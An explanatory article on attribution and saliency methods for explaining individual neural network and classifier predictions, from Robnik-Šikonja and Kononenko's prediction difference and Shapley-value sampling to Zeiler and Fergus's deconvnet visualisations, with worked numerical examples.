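# Visualising deep network decisions: prediction difference analysis and other attribution methods of 2014 to 2017

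## What a map of a network's decision shows

An attribution method takes a trained neural network, one input and one of the network's outputs, and gives each part of the input, or feature, a number for its contribution to that output. With images, the features are pixels or small patches, and software usually paints the numbers over the picture as colours. The result is called an attribution map, saliency map or heat map, and the number for a single feature is called its relevance. In a typical example from *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), a network labels a photograph "cockatoo". The map is red over the bird's face, where the pixels are evidence for the label, and blue over parts of its body, where they are evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the body pixels support the network's second choice, a white wolf.

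What the red and the blue mean depends on the arithmetic inside the network, and on which of several quantities the method measures.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and returns one number per class. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), has 60 million adjustable weights, five convolutional layers and 1,000 outputs. In the years that followed, researchers usually tested attribution methods on AlexNet and similar networks.

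A network uses only a few kinds of operation to turn pixels into outputs. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds the products. In one dimension, the filter (−1, 1) turns the row of pixels 10, 10, 80, 80 into 0, 70, 0, so it responds only to the edge. Training sets the weights, and later convolutions work on the output of earlier ones, which lets them respond to larger patterns such as an eye or a wheel. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows a convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small region, which shrinks the array and makes exact positions matter less. The last layers take weighted sums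 of the remaining values to produce a class score $S_c$ for each class $c$, which can be any number, positive or negative.

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A map of a class's score and a map of its probability can differ for the same image, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. For example, a softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle score falls to 0 and the others stay the same, the probability of the top class rises to 0.79. Because of this dependence, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Zintgraf and colleagues computed maps for both, and point out that a fall in a class's probability can mean less evidence for that class or more evidence for another.

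The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, each of which measures how fast the score changes as one pixel value $x_i$ changes and the rest stay fixed. Backpropagation computes them all together by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. For example, a toy network with two inputs might compute the score $S = 3\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$. At the point (2, 1), the ReLU receives 3 and outputs 3, so the score is 9. The derivative for $x_1$ is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, and the derivative for $x_2$ is 3 × 1 × (−1) = −3. At the point (0, 1), the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, so both derivatives are zero. Max pooling similarly passes the derivative back only to the input with the largest value.

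Training uses backpropagation to work out how to adjust the network's weights. Gradient-based attribution methods hold the weights fixed and carry the derivatives back to the pixels. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has, whereas a method that alters features one at a time must run the network again for each feature.

### One image, or a class in general

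Researchers have put these derivatives to two purposes that readers often confuse, partly because both end in a picture. Simonyan and colleagues pursued both in the same paper. For activation maximisation, a technique that Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009, they started from a blank image and changed its pixels step by step so as to raise

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the penalty term keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. No photograph goes in. What comes out is an artificial image that excites the output for the class as strongly as possible. Their saliency maps, by contrast, start from a particular photograph $I_0$ and rank its pixels by their influence on $S_c(I_0)$.

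Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, call the artificial image produced by activation maximisation an interpretation of the class. They reserve the word "explanation" for the features of a given example that contributed to its classification. They also show that adding a term to pull the artificial image towards a chosen photograph does not turn an interpretation into an explanation. As the pull grows stronger, the result converges to the photograph itself, which does not show which features contributed. Explaining a decision on a given image requires a different kind of output, a number for each pixel.

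The confusion between describing a classifier and explaining one of its decisions is older than deep networks. In medical imaging, researchers commonly plotted the weights of a linear classifier over a picture of the brain. As Zintgraf and colleagues note, such a plot does not depend on the input image, so it is the same for every patient. It describes the classifier but does not explain its decision about a particular patient's scan. Attribution methods, in the sense used here, address that individual decision.

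### Three questions about one feature

Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "car", and someone asks how much a patch on the front wheel mattered. The question could mean at least three things.

A patch's importance in the map could mean how much the network's score would change if the patch changed very slightly. This is sensitivity, and the gradient measures it. Montavon and colleagues point out that sensitivity is limited because it concerns what would make the image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car.

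It could also mean: what would the network's output be if nobody knew what was in the patch? The prediction difference is the prediction with the feature known minus the prediction with it unknown, or $p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) - p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$, where $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ stands for all the features except $x_i$. An ordinary network cannot take "unknown" as an input. The method therefore fills the gap with many possible values $v$ and averages the predictions, weighting each value by its probability:

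$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i},\, x_i = v)$$

The person may instead want to divide the network's score among parts of the image, such as the wheel, the windscreen and the road. These contributions must add up to the difference between the image's score and the score of a baseline, which is a reference input such as an all-black image.

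A linear model shows how much the answers can differ. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, and the model predicts 115,000. Their example covers only sensitivity and contribution. To add a prediction difference, suppose that investors on average put 110,000 dollars into the first investment and 400 into the second, and that the two amounts are unrelated.

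| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested (dollars) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Average amount (dollars) | 110,000 | 400 |
| Sensitivity (the weight) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Prediction difference (dollars) | −10,500 | +6,000 |
| Contribution, baseline of zero (dollars) | +105,000 | +10,000 |

The prediction is almost ten times as sensitive to the second investment as to the first, but the first contributes more than ten times as much to the prediction as the second. The prediction difference for the first investment is negative because this person invested less than people usually do. Someone who did not know the amount would assume 110,000 and predict 125,500 rather than 115,000. All of these numbers are correct. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities, and someone asking where the 115,000 comes from needs the contributions.

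Sensitivity also differs from the other two in its units, which are dollars of capital per dollar invested. Recording the second investment in thousands of dollars raises its sensitivity from 10 to 10,000 but leaves its contribution at 10,000. This is easy to overlook in images because all pixels share one scale.

In a linear model, a feature's sensitivity, contribution and prediction difference all follow from its weight. The sensitivity is the weight itself. The contribution is the weight times the feature's value minus its baseline, and the prediction difference is the same product with the feature's average in place of the baseline. This relation fails in deep networks because the derivative changes between the reference and the actual value. A feature can therefore matter a good deal even where the network is locally insensitive to it. In the toy ReLU network, the gradient at (0, 1)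 is zero for both features. But if $x_1$ were unknown, and equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average output would be 4.5 instead of 0, so the prediction difference for $x_1$ is −4.5.

Ancona and colleagues compared five methods, four based on gradients and one that sets one feature at a time to zero, and proved that they agree when the model is linear. When the model is not linear, none of the five can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features, because each method gives only one number per feature. For example, if two features each suffice for the output (a state called saturation), the output changes only when both are removed.

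Two maps of the same decision may disagree without either being wrong. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, since each defines importance through choices such as the reference input or the way of filling in missing features. They want authors to report those choices along with the map.

### The model and the world

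The people who built these methods wanted, among other things, to find errors in classifiers. A classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting an artefact in its data, and a test set with the same artefact will not reveal it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) recall a case in which attribution maps helped researchers notice that a watermark on the images had become a cue for the class. Another use was in medicine. Zintgraf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell brain scans of HIV patients from scans of healthy people, and it was right 69.3% of the time. They claimed no medical validity for their maps, but a physician with such a tool would want to see which regions drove the output before giving it any weight in a diagnosis. Some scientists also hoped to learn from the models. If a network predicts a disease from thousands of genes,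 a map might point to an unsuspected interaction between genes.

The engineer looking for a watermark uses a map to learn about the model, while the geneticist uses one to learn about the world. A map can be right about the model and still be quite misleading about the world, even when the model makes no errors.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two features. The first is the quantity of interest plus noise, $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \varepsilon$. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first and recovers $y$ exactly. If $y$ is 0.5 and the noise is 2, the features are 2.5 and 2, the model outputs 0.5, and the contributions against a baseline of zero are +2.5 and −2. By this measure, the second feature matters nearly as much as the first. This correctly describes the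 function, since raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, but $x_2$ on its own contains no information about $y$.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and these are common in real data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because baseline blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and a map of its output will assign relevance to age. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from this that age is a risk factor or that the model is broken. Haufe and colleagues infer that methods that explain only the model's function cannot reliably serve any of the purposes people use them for. That seems right for scientific discovery, but it is too strong for finding errors, because an engineer often wants to know which inputs affect the output, whatever the reason. Even then, relevance on a protected attribute such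 as gender may mean only that the model is removing gender's influence from some other feature.

The way a method fills in missing features can affect whether a map reflects the model or the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the Shapley value, a contribution method from game theory. Marginal sampling draws the missing values without regard to the rest of the input, while conditional sampling draws values that are likely given the features still present. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people, then calculated the relevance of a fifth feature, body mass index, which the model never received. The marginal version gave it zero relevance, while the conditional version gave it some because body mass index correlates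 with features that the model does use.

Chen and colleagues argue that the marginal and conditional versions suit different purposes, and they ran a test for each. In the first, they set loan applicants' features to the average, in the order given by the map, to lower the predicted risk of default. The marginal version did much better. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model its relevance is the weight times the distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to the average. In the second, more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, trained a sparse linear model on it, and ranked the genes by average relevance. The conditional version recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, so a map that reflects only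 what the model uses can miss genes that affect the response.

The difference between model and world also makes it hard to judge a map by looking at it. A viewer who sees all the red on the bird has checked only that the map agrees with where the bird is. If the network relied on the branch behind the bird, the map should have red on the branch. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps fit their own expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. Faithfulness, meaning whether a map reflects what the network used, has to be measured separately, and researchers began to propose tests for it in 2015.

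## 2008 to 2010: explaining one prediction by removing a feature

The idea of explaining a prediction by removing a feature comes from work on tables of data, where each row might be a patient and each column a feature such as age or tumour size. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) recall in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that doctors were reluctant to use even accurate machine learning models. Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class, stayed popular in medicine largely because each of its predictions splits into one contribution per feature. Their example is a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The average passenger had a 32% chance of survival, and the model gives her 67%. Her sex raises the estimate, her class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

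Other kinds of model needed their own explanation methods, so anyone who switched to a better model also had to learn a new kind of explanation. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, proposed a single method for every classifier that outputs probabilities. The method treats the classifier as a black box, changing the input and recording how the output changes.

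### Making a feature unknown

The method computes the prediction difference, $p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) - p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$, where the second term is the prediction with feature $x_i$ unknown. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko gave three ways to obtain this term.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to mark it as missing. Naive Bayes can handle this because it multiplies one factor per feature and can leave one out, but few other classifiers can.

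Another way is to retrain the classifier without the feature. This requires the training data and a new model for every feature. The new model is not the one that made the prediction, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) also note in *Explaining by Removing*. If two columns of a table hold the same information and one is removed, the retrained model can use the other even though the original model ignored it.

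The remaining option is the average over possible values described earlier, which leaves the classifier as it is. Strictly, the weight of each value $v$ should be its probability given all the other features, which is hard to estimate when there are many of them. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore assumed that the feature is independent of the rest:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{v} p(x_i = v)\; p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i},\, x_i = v)$$

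Here $p(x_i = v)$ is the share of training examples in which $x_i$ has the value $v$. For a numerical feature, the method divides the range into intervals, tries the midpoint of each, and weights it by the share of examples in that interval. An explanation takes one run of the classifier per value per feature, so 20 features with five values each take 100 runs.

The independence assumption makes this a form of marginal sampling, which can produce inputs that never occur. For example, the method will at some point change the weight of a six-year-old from 20 kilograms to 90 and include the classifier's output for that record in the average, although no training example resembled it. Neighbouring pixels depend on each other even more strongly than age and weight do, so Zintgraf and colleagues replaced this step when they applied the method to images.

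### Measuring the change

Subtracting one probability from the other gives the difference of probabilities. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also offered two logarithmic measures. The information difference is

$$\log_2 p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) - \log_2 p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

and the weight of evidence is

$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid \mathbf{x})}{1 - p(c \mid \mathbf{x})} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})}$$

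The fractions are odds, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A weight of evidence of one bit means that knowing the feature doubles the odds of the class. In all three measures, a positive number is evidence for the class and a negative number is evidence against it, but the measures can differ in how strong they show the evidence to be. In each row below, knowing the feature raises the probability by 0.10.

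| Probability without the feature | Probability with it | Difference | Information difference (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.61 |

The information difference is large only when the class was improbable without the feature. The weight of evidence is large near both ends of the probability scale, and with two classes, the evidence for one equals the evidence against the other. It also suits naive Bayes, because if removing a feature drops its factor from the product, the weights of evidence of all the features add up to the total change in log odds. For the passenger on the Titanic, the change from 32% to 67% is 2.1 bits, which is the sum of the weights for her sex, class and age.

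Both logarithmic measures break down when a classifier is completely certain, because a probability of 1 has infinite odds and a probability of 0 has no logarithm. The Laplace correction avoids this by replacing every probability $p$ with

$$\frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary example of each class to the data. With two classes and 1,000 examples, a probability of 1 becomes 1,001/1,002, while a probability of 0.5 stays where it is.

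### A Boolean example

A function of four features, each 0 or 1, illustrates the method. The class is 1 if $A_1$ is 1 and $A_2$ equals $A_3$, and 0 otherwise. $A_4$ has no effect. Suppose a classifier has learned this function perfectly from all 16 possible inputs, so $N$ is 16.

The input (1, 0, 0, 1) belongs to class 1, and the classifier gives that class a probability of 1. The Laplace correction changes this to 17/18, so the odds are 17 and the log odds are 4.09 bits. If $A_1$ is unknown, it could be 1, which gives class 1, or 0, which gives class 0. The average probability of class 1 is then 0.5, so the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. The weight of evidence for $A_1$ is the difference, 4.09 bits. $A_2$ and $A_3$ also get 4.09 bits, because changing either of them breaks the equality. Changing $A_4$ does not affect the prediction, so its weight of evidence is 0.

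The method identifies the right three features, but their score of 4.09 depends as much on the correction as on the function. If the classifier had learned the same function from 1,000 examples, each of the three would have scored 9.97. Comparing the features of one input is safe, but for very confident classifiers, comparing weights of evidence between models trained on different amounts of data makes little sense.

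Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko designed artificial data sets to test explanation methods, because the true explanation of an artificial function is known in advance. Their experiments showed that better models produce better explanations (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018, *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*). A common test case is xor, in which the class depends on whether an odd number of the important features equal 1. Naive Bayes cannot learn xor because no single feature carries any information about the class.

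A naive Bayes model that has not learned xor does not use the features as xor does, so a faithful explanation of its prediction should differ from the true explanation of the data. This difference is not a fault of the explanation method. Xor is also a favourable case for removing one feature at a time. In Robnik-Šikonja's example with three important features, hiding any one of them drops the probability from 1 to 0.5, so the method detects all three.

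### When either of two reasons is enough

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), by contrast, all four features get a relevance of 0 under all three measures. The input belongs to class 0 for two reasons, since $A_1$ is 0 and $A_2$ differs from $A_3$. Changing a single feature can remove at most one of these reasons, and the other still keeps the input in class 0.

Robnik-Šikonja acknowledges this weakness in the 2018 paper. It is a case of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so measuring sensitivity instead would not help.

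Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the objection with the expression "1 OR 1". Someone who knows logic will answer 1, and will still answer 1 if only one of the values is hidden. Each value therefore gets a contribution of zero and appears not to matter, which they call an incorrect explanation. Each zero is correct on its own, because either value adds nothing for a person who already has the other. The mistake is to read the two zeros together as meaning that the answer had no reasons at all.

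The same problem occurs with trained models. In a follow-up, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) trained a neural network on a standard artificial problem in which the class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth feature is 1. For an input that met both conditions, removing one feature at a time would have given every feature a relevance of 0, although the network had learned both rules.

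Removing features one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. For (1, 0, 0, 1), the difference of probability is 0.5 for each of three features, or 1.5 in total. But the average prediction over all 16 inputs is 0.25, so the features together raised the probability by only 0.75.

### Averaging over all subsets

To deal with saturation, a method has to remove features in groups as well as one at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this with the Shapley value. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should divide what they earn together, given what every smaller group could have earned. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value of a player as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

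Here the players are the $n$ features, and the worth of a group $S$ is the change in the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(\mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{Y}_{\bar S})\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,f(\mathbf{Y})\,]$$

In this formula $f$ is the predicted probability of the class, $\mathbf{x}_S$ holds the known values from the input, and $\mathbf{Y}$ is a random input that supplies the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of what it adds to every group that lacks it:

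$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\Delta(S \cup \{i\}) - \Delta(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ now stands for the set of all features. The weights look less arbitrary if one imagines the features becoming known one after another. Each feature gets the change in the expected prediction at the moment it becomes known, and the Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

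For (0, 0, 1, 0), the expected probability of class 1 starts at 1/4 and ends at 0, so the features' contributions must sum to −1/4. $A_4$ never changes this probability, so it can be left out, leaving six orders of the other three features.

| Order of becoming known | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_2$ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_2, A_1, A_3$ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
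| $A_3, A_1, A_2$ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_2, A_3, A_1$ | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| $A_3, A_2, A_1$ | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Average | −1/6 | −1/24 | −1/24 |

$A_1$ rules out class 1 by itself, so it gets the whole −1/4 unless $A_2$ and $A_3$ both become known first. $A_2$ and $A_3$ can rule out class 1 only together, so whichever becomes known second gets the −1/4, provided that $A_1$ is still unknown. The contributions of −1/6, −1/24, −1/24 and 0 add up to −1/4. The table also shows why removing single features failed. If all values are equally likely, a feature's prediction difference is what it adds when it becomes known last, and here the last feature never adds anything.

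Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves started from interactions, which give the same numbers. $A_1$ alone contributes −1/4, and the pair $A_2$ and $A_3$ contributes −1/4. These sum to −1/2, twice the actual change, so the interaction among all three features must be +1/4. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives $A_1$ −1/4 + 1/12 = −1/6, and each of the others −1/8 + 1/12 = −1/24.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, players with identical effects get equal shares, a player with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares. For the other Boolean input, (1, 0, 0, 1), this division gives shares of 1/3, 5/24, 5/24 and 0. They add up to the total of 3/4, whereas the effects of removing one feature at a time added up to more.

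The four conditions determine how to divide the worth of the groups, but not how to calculate that worth. In the 2009 version, Štrumbelj and his colleagues retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 version instead draws missing values uniformly from each feature's range, so a blood group that one person in a hundred has counts as much as the most common one. The 2013 follow-up allows realistic frequencies but keeps the assumption that features are independent. Covert and colleagues list the 2009 and 2010 versions among 26 explanation methods that remove features, along with SHAP, the 2017 method that made Shapley values popular.

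Some researchers doubt that the Shapley value measures importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest set of values that guarantees the output. It proves that for some Boolean functions an irrelevant feature gets a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. "1 OR 0" shows a milder form of the conflict. The 1 guarantees the result alone, so the 0 is irrelevant by this definition, yet their Shapley values are 3/8 and −1/8 when all four input combinations are equally likely. The −1/8 reflects a change in expectation, because someone who learned only that the second value was 0 would think a result of 1 less likely. A reader who takes it as part of the reason for the result will be misled.

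Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested whether such numbers help people in a study of 122 computer science students for the 2013 paper. In one task, the students saw seven examples of crickets, with body length, humidity, temperature and the number of chirps per minute, and had to predict the chirps for four more. Only temperature mattered. When the students were also shown the contributions, which were zero for length and humidity in every example, their predictions improved significantly. This held for a second task about insecticides and for students who got a different task the second time. However, the students always did the task with explanations last, so practice may account for some of the gain. The test also used only three features, far fewer than a photograph has.

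### Estimating the value by sampling

An exact calculation needs the worth of every subset, which means $2^n$ of them. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and each one requires an average over the possible values of the missing features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced both the sum over subsets and the average over values with random draws. To estimate the contribution of feature $i$, their algorithm repeats the following steps $m$ times:

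1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input $\mathbf{y}$.
2. Copy $\mathbf{y}$, and overwrite the features that come before $i$ in the order with their values from the real input $\mathbf{x}$.
3. Make a second copy in which feature $i$ also has its value from $\mathbf{x}$.
4. Run the classifier on both copies and subtract the first prediction from the second.

The estimate is the average of the $m$ differences. Suppose the algorithm is estimating the contribution of $A_2$ for (0, 0, 1, 0), and draws the order $A_3, A_2, A_1, A_4$ and the random input (1, 1, 0, 1). The first copy takes $A_3$ from the real input and becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which belongs to class 1. The second also takes $A_2$ and becomes (1, 0, 1, 1), which belongs to class 0, so the difference is −1. Out of every 24 draws, on average two give −1, one gives +1 and 21 give 0, so the expected difference is −1/24,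 the exact contribution.

The estimate is right on average, and its accuracy depends on the variance $\sigma^2$ of the differences. To keep the error below $e$ with 99% probability, the algorithm needs about $2.58^2\,\sigma^2 / e^2$ draws. The variance cannot exceed 1, so an error below 0.01 takes at most about 65,000 draws per feature, however many features there are. For $A_2$ in the example, the variance is 0.12, so about 8,200 draws are enough. In experiments on small artificial data sets, Štrumbelj and Kononenko found the error reasonably low after about 1,000 draws per feature. Most explanations took less than a minute on a 2010 laptop.

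Their 2013 paper reduced the computation by using more draws for the features whose differences vary most. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) improved the estimate in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* by combining random draws with a fitted model of the function. They report errors up to 11 times lower than those of the most popular sampling method.

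In 2010 the method was limited to a few hundred features. On a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a slower classifier took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this limit a minor loss, since an explanation with a hundred or more numbers would be hard to take in anyway. A heat map lets people take in thousands of values at once as coloured pixels, but it doesn't reduce the computation. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), a single map would take about 100 million runs of the network, at 1,000 draws per pixel and two runs per draw.

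## 2013 to 2014: projecting activations back to the image and covering parts of it

In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes and may make five guesses for each. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong, was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up (ImageNet, 2012). The runner-up used image descriptors designed by people, such as summaries of the edge directions around a point. AlexNet had learned its own descriptors from 1.3 million labelled photographs, and nobody knew what most of those descriptors were.

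Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called this lack of insight "deeply unsatisfactory". They argued that researchers who didn't know why a network worked could improve it only by trial and error. They introduced a method that projected an activation back to the pixels, and a much simpler test in which they covered part of the photograph and observed how the output changed.

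### Running the network backwards

A filter produces an array of numbers called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. The filters of the first layer act on pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small pictures. A filter in the fourth layer has weights for hundreds of feature maps from the layer below, so plotting those weights would not help a viewer.

Zeiler and Fergus therefore projected activations back to the image with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, had designed an earlier version to learn features from unlabelled images. The 2013 version learns nothing and reuses the filters of the trained network. It works as follows:

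1. Run the network on a photograph. In every pooling region, record which position held the maximum. These records are the switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch gives, with zeros everywhere else in the region.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter with the transposed filters: each value adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below.
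6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is an array of pixels.

Layers without pooling skip the third step. For a small example, take an image of two rows and three columns and the filter (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Convolution gives a 2 by 2 feature map, and max pooling keeps its largest number:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&10&80\\10&30&30\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&70\\20&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;70$$

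The switch records "top right". On the way back, unpooling returns the 70 to that corner, the ReLU changes nothing, and the transposed filter writes −70 and 70 on the two pixels that produced it:

$$70\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&70\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&-70&70\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result shows a step from dark to bright in the top row, where the image has one. It does not recover the original values of 10 and 80, and the weaker edge in the bottom row is lost because it was not the maximum. Without the switch, the 70 might have gone to the bottom right corner, and the result would show an edge where the image has two equally bright pixels.

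In a deeper network, the next rectification would remove the −70. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps are never negative on the way up, so their reconstructions should not be negative either. The procedure is otherwise close to backpropagation. In the published version of 2014, they say they also tried zeroing the positions where the ReLU had blocked the signal on the way up, but the pictures were much less clear. Clarity is a weak reason for leaving out this step if the aim is to show what the network used.

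The switches also make these pictures harder to interpret, because they depend on the photograph and supply much of the fine detail. In the 2011 model, Zeiler and colleagues kept the strongest activations and altered only the switches. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling region blurred the reconstruction, and putting it at the centre of the region made the lines jitter. Zeiler's thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), reports a related test on a network that picks pooling positions at random, favouring the larger activations. Zeiler projected the network's third layer back to a photograph of a horse. When every position was equally likely instead, almost all of the image's structure vanished. A crisp dog's face in a deconvnet picture therefore partly reflects where the photograph had edges, and its crispness is not evidence that the chosen activation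 encodes a face.

### The nine strongest activations

Activation maximisation produces a single image, which does not show how far the input can vary before a unit stops responding. Zeiler and Fergus instead found the nine strongest activations of a feature map in the validation photographs and projected each one separately back to the image. They showed the results for randomly selected maps from layers 2 to 5, beside the matching patches of the photographs.

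| Layer | What the nine projections typically showed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The projections sometimes revealed a shared feature that was hard to see in the patches alone. For one map in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common because they had different objects in the foreground. The projections left out the objects and showed the grass behind them.

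This is good evidence that the layers form a hierarchy, since the maps were selected at random and the pattern is clear. It is weaker evidence about any single map, because the nine strongest activations in 50,000 photographs are extreme cases. A map that peaks on dogs' faces may respond at half strength to many other things. Zeiler and Fergus note another limitation, that each picture shows only one activation, whereas many act together in a layer.

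### A change to the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find faults in training. When they saw a few first-layer filters grow to dominate the rest, they capped the magnitude of every filter. Projections made at different stages of training showed that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50, which was a reason not to stop training early.

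Zeiler and Fergus are most specific about a fault in AlexNet's first layer. Its filters covered 11 by 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, a step known as the stride. Some filters responded to very fine detail and others to broad areas of colour, with little in between. The second layer's pictures showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. For example, stripes that repeat every five pixels look like stripes that repeat every 20 when only every fourth pixel is sampled. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. The new pictures were free of aliasing, and the top-5 validation error of a single network fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%.

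However, the two networks differed in more than the first layer. The new one also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5. AlexNet's connections in those layers were sparse because its designers had split it between two graphics processors. For comparison, Zeiler's thesis includes a network that kept the old first layer but had many more feature maps in layers 3 to 5.

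| First layer | Feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5 | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11, stride 4 (AlexNet replication) | 384, 384, 256 | 18.1% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 384, 384, 256 | 16.5% |
| 11 × 11, stride 4 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 16.4% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 16.0% |

The wider network did as well as the redesigned one, even though it still had the aliasing. Among the wide networks, the new first layer accounts for at most 0.4 points, a quarter of the 1.6 points in the original comparison. The pictures seem to have exposed a real defect, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from repairing it. Zeiler found the wider network by varying the layer sizes and measuring the error, the kind of trial and error the pictures were meant to replace.

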